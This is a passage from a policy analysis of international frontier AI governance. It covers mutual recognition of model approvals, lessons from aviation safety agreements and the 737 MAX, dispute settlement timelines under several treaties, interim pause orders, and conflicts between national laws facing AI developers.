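Developers will also try to influence the rule during the consultation. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the draft AI Act while its leaders publicly called for regulation. A company that works in several countries can tell each government that the others are about to choose the weaker text. The agreement could require governments to publish companies' submissions, with trade secrets removed, and share the full versions with each other. Companies might then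 make more of their case in private meetings, so officials would need to record those too. The parties should still listen to developers, who may be the first to notice that a threshold excludes a dangerous model or covers a harmless one.

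## When can one country accept another's approval of a developer or model?

Two countries can keep different rules but agree that a test, an approval or even a whole set of laws from one counts in the other, so that a developer doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. This saves time and money if the foreign regulator is competent, but if it isn't, one bad decision can let a dangerous model into several markets.

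### Results, approvals and whole sets of rules

The narrowest option is to accept test results. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's laboratory data on chemicals if the laboratory followed shared test guidelines and good laboratory practice. A Japanese regulator does not repeat a German toxicity study, but it still decides whether to allow the chemical. Similarly, Japan could accept a British measurement of how much a model helps people make a pathogen but still decide that the model helps too much.

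A country that recognises approvals also accepts the foreign regulator's conclusion. Equivalence goes further, because the country accepts that a developer meets domestic requirements by following different foreign rules.

| What the host state accepts | What it still decides | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Whether the model is safe enough | The laboratory's methods and honesty |
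| Approvals | Its own safety rules and any emergency action | The foreign regulator's judgement, and its independence from developers |
| Equivalent rules | Whether the foreign rules still achieve the same result | The foreign regulator, legislature and courts |

Equivalence can end suddenly because it depends on a wide range of foreign law. The EU lets companies send personal data to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the adequacy finding for the Privacy Shield, a scheme for sending data to the United States, mainly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. More than 5,000 companies had joined the scheme, and they immediately lost it as a legal basis for transfers, although they could not have changed the surveillance law.

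### How the aviation agreement works

The closest working model for private manufacturers is the US–EU agreement on civil aviation safety, in force since 1 May 2011 according to European Sources Online. Under Article 4, in EASA's *Consolidated Version of the Agreement between the USA and the EU* (2025), each side accepts the other's approvals on terms set out in annexes, but does not generally accept the other's standards. A Boeing aircraft therefore has to meet European requirements to fly for a European airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can check compliance with many of them on Europe's behalf.

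The approvals accepted under the agreement come mainly from the FAA and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. They can include findings by a manufacturer's own staff, because both sides let regulators delegate checks to people in industry. Article 4 gives delegated findings the same validity as the regulator's own if the delegation system existed when the agreement took effect. Newer delegation systems must first go through confidence-building measures.

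The FAA and the European Commission chair the agreement's joint committee, the Bilateral Oversight Board. It decides by consensus, can amend the annexes, and discusses draft laws early enough for either side to raise problems.

Detailed technical procedures determine how closely the second regulator reviews a design. If a change is classed as "basic" under these procedures, the second regulator normally issues its own approval without repeating the technical review. For other changes, it concentrates on new technology, differences between the two sets of standards, and features that have caused safety problems before.

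Several clauses let each side check whether it should still trust the other. Each regulator may take part in the other's internal quality checks and must help the other gain "unimpeded access" to companies for inspections. The regulators also exchange accident data on request. The board has gradually reduced duplicate checks. It introduced automatic acceptance of certain standard parts in 2016, then reduced involvement and fees for design approvals in 2018.

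If consultations fail to settle a disagreement about approvals, either side can stop accepting the disputed type with 30 days' notice. Approvals from before that date stay valid. Article 15 also lets each side change its own rules and take immediate safety action, as long as it informs the other within 15 days of acting.

Europe could not yet copy this arrangement for American AI models, because the United States has no federal regulator that approves them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has extended its voluntary testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as CSIS reports, but the testing does not lead to a licence. For now, the European AI Office could accept only the centre's test results.

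### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA accepted the design the same month. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

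China's regulator was the first to ground the aircraft nationally, on 11 March. EASA followed on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA had approved the design, but it acted later than several regulators that had relied on its work. A home regulator has its own reputation and a large domestic company to consider, so an AI agreement should never make a host state wait for the home state before suspending a model.

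The FAA had approved the aircraft on incomplete information and without fully understanding it, and EASA had accepted the FAA's judgement. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. In October 2019 a joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

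EASA set four conditions for the MAX's return to service: it had to approve the design changes itself instead of relying on the FAA, complete a broader review of the design, understand the two accidents sufficiently, and be satisfied with pilots' training. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, and EASA on 27 January 2021. Their requirements were similar, but EASA explicitly let pilots switch off a false stall warning that might distract them, and temporarily banned autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

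The aviation agreement stayed in force. EASA's revision history shows that on 19 November 2020, one day after the FAA's decision, the oversight board adopted new terms for basic design changes and restored a 5% fee reduction. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, meanwhile promised more independent review of American projects. Europe could trust the FAA's judgement of novel systems less and still accept its work on routine ones. Under an AI agreement, the host state could likewise examine each new generation of models itself but accept the home regulator's approval of minor updates.

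Grounding works less well for some models than for aircraft. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. The host state should have a chance to review a downloadable model before its release, even if it normally accepts the home state's approvals.

### When recognition lapses

Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. A 1999 agreement between the EU and Switzerland let manufacturers in many industries sell in both markets after one conformity assessment. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect on 26 May 2021, the two sides needed to update the chapter on those products. The EU refused without progress on a wider treaty about its relationship with Switzerland, and the Swiss government abandoned talks on that treaty the day the rules took effect.

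Swiss manufacturers immediately became ordinary foreign suppliers, although their devices were no less safe than before. To keep selling in the EU, they had to change their labels and appoint a representative there who shared legal responsibility for the product. The industry association Swiss Medtech estimated the cost at 114 million francs initially and 75 million francs a year after that. The Commission also stopped recognising existing certificates from Switzerland's own assessment body, whereas the aviation agreement would have kept earlier approvals valid.

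Switzerland continued to accept EU certificates without the same treatment in return, because its hospitals needed the products. But it required foreign manufacturers to appoint a Swiss representative, so EU companies faced extra costs too. Recognition lapsed more than five years ago and would return only with the Bilaterals III package.

An AI developer could lose its market in the same way because of a dispute over fishing or tariffs. The agreement could prevent this by letting a party withdraw recognition only over safety or the reliability of the other party's regulator. If an update is late, existing approvals should stay valid for a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the host state has evidence that a model is dangerous. Small countries without a testing institute could also accept foreign approvals unilaterally, as Switzerland did, although their own developers would get nothing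 in return.

### Equivalence in American state law

Three American states have already written equivalence clauses into their frontier AI laws, though these cover future federal rules, not foreign ones. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes the same basic procedure in California, New York and Illinois. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead of the state one. After that, following the federal standard counts as complying with the corresponding state requirement, and breaching it is a violation of state law.

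In California and New York, the clause covers only reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois also applies it to developers' safety frameworks and independent audits. CSIS found that earlier versions of the California and New York bills also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement before the bills became law.

If Congress required developers to report every serious incident within 48 hours, New York could easily designate the rule, since its own deadline is 72 hours. California's choice would be harder because the federal deadline would be stricter than its usual 15 days but looser than the 24 hours it allows when someone's life is in imminent danger. Its agency would have to decide whether to treat the federal rule as substantially equivalent overall or designate it only for ordinary incidents.

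This design would suit an international agreement because the host country keeps its power to enforce. If Japan designated a British reporting rule and a developer chose to follow it, Japan could punish a breach under Japanese law even if Britain did nothing. Japan would still need to see the reports, so the agreement should require Britain to forward them. An American state could probably designate a foreign standard in its own statute, but it could not commit to doing so by treaty, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

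The clause is less useful if the foreign rule changes after the designation. California's law requires the agency to revoke a designation that no longer qualifies. In an international version, the home state should notify the host state of every amendment, and the developer should have a short period to resume complying with the host state's rule.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Each of these arrangements requires one government to judge another. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving that task to an International AI Organization, which would certify countries' regulatory systems rather than companies or models. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

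Under one version of the standards, a certified country would have to license the building or release of frontier models above a computing threshold, which Trager and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 operations. It would also have to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and the companies that train these models. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the organisation's inspectors would not normally need to enter a laboratory. Trager and colleagues expect this to reassure governments that fear the theft of their companies' technology.

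Trager and colleagues borrow parts of the system from international organisations for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Under their proposal, a country might have to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. International sanctions usually fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost, but under this rule a government that did nothing would lose market access. They admit that if a large market left, one country after another could follow, since access to the remaining markets would be worth less.

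If a country lost its certificate because its regulator was weak, every company there would lose access to foreign markets, even those with excellent safety practices. The proposal lets the organisation monitor companies directly when their government asks for help, which would mainly benefit countries with small regulators. It would be fairer to let a developer from an uncertified country apply to a host regulator individually, at its own expense. But this exception should be hard to get, or governments would have less reason to improve their regulators.

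Import bans would also be harder to apply to software than to aircraft. A factory may use a foreign model to design a product that shows no trace of the model, and customers can use a model online through a company in a third country. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to deal with software.

Governments have built some of the supporting institutions since 2023. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a network of national institutes that test models together and, in February 2026, published points of agreement on automated evaluation. A new United Nations scientific panel on AI issued a preliminary report in July. None of these bodies certifies national regulators, and certification is not among the tasks that WAICO's members have announced for it.

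The November 2026 report also surveys 24 countries, including the United States, China and Britain. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity". The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-wrote the 2023 certification proposal, is one of the leaders of the programme behind the survey.

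That figure is only a rough guide. The survey combines three subjects in one indicator and counts membership of general accreditation networks that do not deal specifically with AI, so it may overstate how many countries could recognise an approval of a frontier model. But it used only public information and might have missed some arrangements. More than half of the countries took part in international work on standards and evaluation methods, which suggests that governments find it easier to discuss tests than to rely on each other's decisions.

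### Would developers choose the weakest regulator?

If every member accepted any other member's approval without common minimum rules, developers could seek approval in lenient states, as the seabed chamber feared mining companies would. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists preventing this "regulatory venue shopping" among the aims of making countries' rules more consistent.

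Even competent regulators make mistakes, and free choice multiplies them. Suppose ten regulators can each approve a model for the whole group, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a particular dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can try all ten, the chance that at least one passes it is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Regulators would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure should be lower, but the risk would still be well above that of a single regulator. The agreement should let each developer apply only in its home state and require it to disclose any earlier refusal, even if it has since moved its headquarters.

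Common minimum requirements would limit the damage if the home regulator were weak. The four duties that most Western frameworks share are too general to do this, because they do not specify how much risk is too much. The requirements should therefore list the dangerous capabilities that every regulator must test for and the results that rule out approval. They should also cover security, since no regulator can control a stolen model.

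The host state also needs a right to re-test. In shipping, the flag state certifies a ship, but since 1982 European port authorities have cooperated to inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. They also rank flag states by their record and inspect ships from poorly ranked states more often. AI regulators could similarly re-test a random sample of approved models, with a larger sample from countries whose approvals had often proved wrong.

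Re-testing requires access to the model, which raises the same fears about trade secrets as advance reporting does. The host state's experts could run their tests on the developer's servers without copying the model. If the developer refused, the host state should be free to reject the approval.

### Can regulators rely on each other's tests?

The same model can pass one country's test and fail another's. The World Internet Conference report attributes such conflicts to differences in risk categories, benchmarks and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The network's first joint testing exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, also found that small differences in method could affect the results.

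The countries also look for different dangers. The American state bills that CSIS compared define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A thorough American assessment could therefore leave out large-scale manipulation. Europe could accept the assessment's findings on biological weapons and still ask for a separate assessment of manipulation.

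Regulators can therefore start before they have standardised everything. They could first have several institutes test the same model, compare the results and find out why they differ. Recognition could begin with the tests that give consistent results. Each test report should describe the prompts, tools, number of attempts and safeguards, so that a foreign regulator can judge whether a low score reflects a safe model or a weak test. The World Internet Conference report recommends a similar order, with joint evaluations first and recognition of results later. Recognising test results is also the most plausible form of recognition between the United States and China, because neither would have to accept the other's decision about what is safe.

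### What if the model changes after approval?

A developer may update an AI model several times a year, whereas an aircraft design changes slowly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that such frequent updates undermine traditional safety certification, which assumes that the approved system stays the same. Further training, new tools or a new setting can alter a model's behaviour. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know that the developer has changed it.

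One proposal is for developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. They would keep updating it as they test and monitor the system. Regulators or accredited outsiders would check each version, and a registry would store the validated ones. A foreign regulator deciding whether to recognize the home state's approval could use the registry to see which version the home state had examined and what had changed since.

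An approval should cover a particular version of the model together with its safeguards, tools and permissions. A digital fingerprint can show whether the model itself has changed, but not whether the developer has, for example, given it access to a bank's payment system. The developer would have to declare such changes and face penalties for omitting them.

Fully re-testing a model after every update would be slow and could discourage developers from fixing security problems. A treaty could borrow the aviation agreement's distinction between basic and other changes. A developer could correct a minor fault under the existing approval and notify both regulators. It would need a new approval before substantially retraining the model, removing a safeguard or letting the model act with much less supervision. Regulators would have to agree on examples of each in advance, because developers will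 usually prefer to call their updates minor.

Some risks change even if the developer does nothing. For example, users may discover that an old model can carry out a cyberattack when combined with a new tool. Approvals should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps twelve months, and the host state should be able to request an earlier review if it has new evidence.

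## Who settles a dispute between the governments, and how fast?

Even with agreed examples, a home regulator may call an update minor while a host regulator considers it a new model. If they cannot agree, the matter becomes a dispute between their governments. In treaties that provide for disputes, the process usually starts with an informal question and ends, if necessary, with a binding ruling.

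### From a question to a ruling

Suppose Britain suspects that an American developer trained a model above an agreed limit without reporting it. Britain would first ask the United States for clarification. The answer would have no legal force, but it could end the matter by showing that the training run was within the limit. If Britain were not satisfied, the two governments would consult and could agree on any solution. They could also take the problem to a joint committee. Some committees can adopt an interpretation that binds every party, but most decide by consensus, so either government could block the interpretation.

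An expert panel can establish facts and recommend changes without either government's agreement. Its report is often not binding, but it can still have an effect. In December 2018 the EU complained that South Korea's labour laws fell short of their trade agreement. A panel partly agreed in January 2021, and South Korea ratified three international labour conventions that April. The EU could not have imposed tariffs if South Korea had refused. The South Korean government already wanted to ratify the conventions, so the panel was probably only part of the reason it did.

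An arbitral tribunal or court can decide what the treaty means and whether a government broke it, and its ruling binds the governments in the case. It could hold that the United States should have reported the training run, but it could not lower the threshold, even if it was out of date.

### How common are these clauses?

Many treaties have no procedure for settling disputes. In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions*, Koremenos (2007) found one in only about half of a random sample of agreements. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) also reports a clause on disputes in about half of its sample, which comes from the United Nations' treaty collection and covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. The share was under a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements.

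These figures include any clause on disputes, even one that only requires negotiation. Binding procedures are rarer. Guzman, in *The Cost of Credibility*, explains why governments might avoid them even when they intend to comply. A binding procedure makes a promise more credible because a government loses more by breaking it. But if the government breaks the promise anyway, the procedure can leave the two sides worse off in total. A retaliatory tariff, for example, also raises prices for consumers in the country that imposes it.

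Koremenos relates the choice of whether to include a dispute clause to the kind of problem governments are trying to solve. On that view, the case for one in a frontier AI agreement is strong, because a secret training run could be very valuable and other governments would struggle to detect it. Governments might still reject a binding clause.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets any party ask another to explain a suspected breach. The other party must reply within 10 days with enough information to answer the concern. The complaining government can also send its question through the convention's 41-member Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours, and the other party again has 10 days to reply. If the answer is inadequate, the council can ask for a group of experts to examine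 the evidence and report on the facts.

The complaining government can request a special session of all the parties if the concern remains unresolved after 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent. The session needs the support of a third of the parties. At the session, the parties may recommend any measure they consider appropriate.

A government that doesn't want to exchange letters can demand a challenge inspection, though no party has ever done so. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its border. The council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request, and neither government involved can vote.

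Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two governments can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both consent (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes*). The convention's council or full conference can ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. In especially serious cases, the conference must alert the General Assembly and the Security Council, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*.

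A government can reply quickly without resolving the dispute. In October 2021, 45 countries used Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia responded with its own questions, and the exchange resolved nothing. Punishment has been slow even where investigators found clear evidence. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks in Ltamenah that prompted the decision.

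### The World Trade Organization

WTO members can force a case to a ruling. If consultations don't settle a complaint within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel, and members can block the request only if all of them agree, including the complainant. The panel should normally give its report to the two sides within six months of its members' appointment. An appeal should take no more than 90 days. According to the WTO's guide, the whole process takes about a year, or 15 months with an appeal. The losing government then normally has up to 15 months to comply before the winner can retaliate.

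Real cases take longer. Indonesia's complaint about American clove cigarettes took two years from the request for consultations to the appeal ruling. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in October 2004 and waited until October 2019 for arbitrators to allow it to retaliate against up to $7.5 billion of European trade a year.

Since December 2019 the WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the three members it needs to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments because it believed the judges had exceeded their powers and ignored their deadlines. A government that loses before a panel can now prevent the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The EU, China, Japan and several other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves instead. In July 2025 arbitrators under this arrangement largely sided with the EU over Chinese court orders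 that stopped companies from enforcing their patents abroad. China therefore accepts outside rulings on some technology disputes, but the United States hasn't joined the arrangement.

### The two AI texts

The Council of Europe's AI convention has the weakest procedure of the four. Article 29 directs governments to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference of the Parties. It sets no deadline, and neither government can compel the other to accept a ruling. According to LexBlog, the conference can make recommendations on interpretation and help parties reach a friendly settlement. LexBlog considers enforcement against a party unlikely but expects the conference to increase public pressure. A recommendation might eventually clarify what "deployment" means, but it would do little about a dangerous model already in training.

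Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets much shorter deadlines. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues chose five days, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, because digital developments spread quickly, and they suspect that even this may be too long. If the explanation doesn't resolve the complaint, the executive council can request documents from the technical body, hold closed technical sessions, and decide whether there was a violation.

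The council has no deadline for that decision. Its two initial members, the United States and China, each have a veto, and no rule stops an accused government from voting, so either country could block a finding against itself. Either could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a large majority to stop one. The five-day reply would therefore be the last guaranteed step in a dispute between the two countries.

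*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft for the general public on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the 36-hour and five-day limits but has a council of 15. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected members. Most decisions need only a majority, so no single government could block a finding. Washington and Beijing would probably see that as a reason to prefer the two-member council.

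### How much would AI change during a dispute?

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task that a system can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. Assume that this length doubles about every four months, in line with several estimates from 2026. Over a procedure that lasts m months, it grows by a factor of

2^(m/4).

The table applies this to the deadlines and to two actual WTO cases.

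| Procedure | Step | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, Article XI | Acknowledgement | 36 hours | 1.01 times |
| | Clarification | 5 days | 1.03 times |
| | Executive council's decision | No deadline | Unknown |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Reply | 10 days | 1.06 times |
| | Right to request a special session of all parties | 60 days | 1.4 times |
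| WTO | Ruling without an appeal | About 12 months | 8 times |
| | Ruling with an appeal | About 15 months | 13 times |
| | Clove cigarettes, with an appeal | 24 months | 64 times |
| | Russia – Traffic in Transit, without an appeal | 31 months | About 215 times |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Negotiation | No deadline | Unknown |

Two governments might disagree about whether a model that can complete an eight-hour task needs outside testing. If a tribunal took 12 months to rule, the newest models could by then complete 64-hour tasks, and few customers would still use the model in dispute.

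The calculation measures the pace of development, not risk. The likelihood of a disaster also depends on a model's safeguards, what it has access to and who uses it, so a model that completes tasks eight times as long is not eight times as likely to cause one. Some dangers may appear suddenly when a model acquires a particular skill, and others may not depend on task length at all. The four-month rate could also change. The model in dispute does not become more capable during the proceedings unless its developer continues to train it.

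Even so, the gap between the first steps and the last ones is large enough to matter. A frontier AI agreement could keep the five-day reply and give an expert panel perhaps 30 days to establish the facts. Task length would have grown by about a fifth by then. A tribunal could take longer over the legal question if somebody had already dealt with the immediate danger.

### A political council or an independent tribunal?

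The best argument for a political council is that powerful governments might accept one. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about American support for rebels. China refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award. Both governments might be even less willing to let outside judges rule on their most advanced AI systems. A council can also negotiate. For example, it could let a developer finish a training run under extra monitoring, whereas a court might only be able to rule on whether the run was legal.

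But council members may vote with their allies, or fail to decide anything. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria, shortly after the investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. No single party to the chemical weapons convention had a veto, so the next year the parties were able to vote 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible instead.

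Excluding the governments in a dispute from the vote on it is a simple way to reduce bias. This would not work for Scher and colleagues' council as it stands, because a dispute between the United States and China would leave nobody to vote.

An independent tribunal has to explain its decision, and a small country can win before one. Critics reasonably worry that judges lack the technical knowledge to assess a training run, but a recent case suggests that arbitrators can handle scientific evidence and work fairly quickly. In 2024 Britain banned fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds eat, in parts of its waters. The EU objected because the ban mainly affected Danish boats. About a year after the EU asked for consultations, a tribunal accepted the science behind the ban but found that Britain had not properly weighed the EU's fishing rights in English waters.

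Still, fish stock estimates based on surveys are easier to check than a developer's claims about a secret model. The judges in an AI case would need their own experts to inspect logs and run tests, so that they wouldn't have to choose between the two governments' witnesses.

Combining independent experts, a council and a tribunal seems more promising than relying on a council or a tribunal alone. The experts would establish the facts, and their findings would stand unless the council unanimously rejected them, a rule the WTO uses for panel reports. The council would decide how to respond, with the governments in the dispute excluded from the vote, and the tribunal would settle legal questions that might recur. The United States and China might still refuse a tribunal, but they could perhaps accept binding fact-finding, since it would also protect them from false accusations.

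### When a government claims national security

Any tribunal would soon face national security claims, because a government could use one to justify almost any departure from an AI treaty. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel ruled for the first time on how far panels could review such claims.

Russia had restricted Ukrainian trucks and trains crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It relied on an exception in the WTO's agreement on goods, which allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the panel could not review its decision. The United States, a third party in the case, also considered the matter unreviewable.

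The panel disagreed. It decided for itself whether there was a war or an emergency, and held that ordinary political or economic differences would not be enough. Russia could define its own essential security interests, but had to do so in good faith and explain them adequately. The measures also needed a plausible connection to those interests, but the panel left it to Russia to judge whether they were necessary.

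Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had deteriorated so badly since 2014 that the panel easily found an emergency, and restricting transit across the border was a plausible response. A weak claim can fail the same test. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the cases.

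Suppose an AI treaty with the same exception promised foreign regulators access to models for testing. If an order like the American directive of June 2026 cut off that access, the United States would have to identify an emergency and explain how the order helped protect its security, but it would not have to prove that it needed to exclude British testers. A government that blocked foreign models to gain an advantage in a tariff dispute would fail this test, but many governments that sincerely overreacted would pass it.

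A treaty about frontier AI needs a narrower security exception because so much of what it covers concerns security. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general security exception. Under its Article IX, an inspected state may protect sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the convention, but must still make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance. An AI agreement could similarly let a government withhold military details while requiring it to report incidents and stop dangerous training runs. Experts with security clearance could check whether the withheld information was irrelevant to the agreement. Governments will resist this, and some might refuse to join without a broader exception.

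### Stopping the danger before the ruling

Interim measures preserve the situation while a dispute continues. The International Court of Justice can order them if the claimed rights are plausible and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. It can act quickly. On 3 March 1999, one day after Germany asked for help, it ordered the United States to try to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen in Arizona. Arizona executed him the same day. The court ruled in 2001 that such orders are binding. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine's request, it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia ignored the order.

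The WTO has no comparable procedure. It usually requires the losing government to change its rule, but not to compensate for damage done during the case. This approach would suit AI poorly, because a later change in the law could not remove the copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has stronger tools, although they are outside its article on disputes. The technical body can order a developer to pause a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. If inspectors cannot verify how a group of chips is being used, the chips must stay off. Verification methods may include a remote switch that lets the executive council disable the chips. However, the United States or China might use its veto to protect its own developer from a pause.

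The treaty could let a small panel of independent experts order a pause of up to 14 days. The council could extend the pause, but could cancel it only if the complaining government agreed. Idle chips would make a pause costly, as they would a standstill, so a cheaper order might sometimes be enough, such as requiring the developer to preserve its logs and a copy of the model. To discourage frivolous requests, the treaty could borrow a rule from the chemical weapons convention, whose council can consider making a government pay part of the cost of an inspection if it abused its right to request one.

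Once a violation is found, the draft's council can require more monitoring, make the government give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions" under Article XII, the most controversial part of the draft. These can include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

Article XII allows a government to attack only if there is credible evidence that another government or other actor is breaking the agreement in order to develop superintelligence, or is about to. The attack must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, other measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first. The attacking government has to explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. The government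 does not need the executive council's approval beforehand, but the council reviews the attack afterwards.

This could encourage escalation. From outside, a data centre that serves customers may look much like one that trains a prohibited model, so a government could attack the wrong one by mistake. A state, especially a nuclear-armed one, would find it hard to keep a promise not to retaliate after foreign missiles had hit a company's buildings. If the United States attacked, it could veto a later finding that its action was unjustified. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model qualifies. Countries outside the agreement would not have consented to any of these rules.

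Scher and colleagues reply that governments will act to protect themselves regardless of a treaty's terms. They consider the threat essential for deterrence and argue that stating it openly clarifies the incentives and allows the treaty to limit abuse. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They also hope that governments will wait for a ruling because the deadlines in Article XI are short.

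The argument for clear limits is sensible, but the Iranian example also supports the critics. Iran responded to the strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so inspectors lost access when they most needed to know what remained. An AI agreement would lose much of its value if the same thing happened to its inspectors. A safer agreement would leave out the advance permission for military force and concentrate on measures that governments can reverse, such as cutting off chips and cloud computing. A determined government could still attack, but it would have less legal cover.

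### When the evidence belongs to a company

A government with five days to answer a complaint about a training run may not have the information it needs, because the developer has the logs, the test results and the model. Each party therefore needs a domestic law that lets its regulator demand these records within a day or two and punishes developers for destroying them. Without such a law, the government could meet the deadline by truthfully replying that it didn't know.

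A government may also prefer not to share what it obtains. In a WTO case about Canadian support for Bombardier's aircraft, Canada refused to give a panel details of one financing deal, partly on grounds of business confidentiality. The Appellate Body held in 1999 that governments must answer a panel's requests for information, and that a panel may draw unfavourable conclusions if they refuse. An AI treaty should include this rule for governments that refuse to cooperate. A government that tried to get the records but met resistance from the developer should instead have to suspend the developer's licence until the developer complies.

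Experts could do most of the fact-finding on the developer's premises. They might compare the developer's electricity use and chip logs with its declared training run, or repeat part of the computation. The tribunal would receive their conclusions but not the source code. The accused government should be able to challenge those conclusions, so its own cleared specialists would need to see the underlying evidence. Experts from a rival developer should not take part.

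Employees are another source of evidence, particularly if a company and its government are both hiding a training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans retaliation against whistleblowers who report violations in good faith, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and requires governments to offer them asylum. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so a tribunal should look for supporting technical evidence before it orders anything permanent.

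Remedies also have to apply to the company. The draft lets the executive council require a government to give up AI hardware, but in the United States private companies own much of that hardware. The government would have to take it from them under domestic law and might have to pay compensation. Other remedies would be easier to apply. The home state could suspend the developer's licence, and host states could stop it from selling the model or renting computing power until the developer fixed the problem. Other developers from the same country could continue operating.

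Even these measures would depend on national legislation, because American courts declined to enforce international decisions as domestic law in *Medellín* and *NRDC v. EPA*. The implementing law should require regulators to carry out a pause order immediately and let a domestic court review it afterwards. It should also give the developer a chance to be heard, because a dispute between two governments could otherwise shut down its model without its input.

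## What can the developer do when governments disagree about its duties?

Even a developer willing to obey a pause order it considers unfair cannot obey two orders that contradict each other. Suppose a British regulator orders an American developer to let British inspectors test an unreleased model by Friday, but on Wednesday the US Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using that model. The developer would break American export law by letting the inspectors in and British law by turning them away.

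The American directive of June 2026 came close to creating this conflict. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If a binding British order had required more tests that week, Anthropic would have had to break one country's law.

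One government may also penalise what another requires. In August 2025 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about foreign laws such as Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, which can require a company to weaken its encryption. He warned that if a company promises encryption and then weakens it for a foreign government, it may be deceiving its customers under American law.

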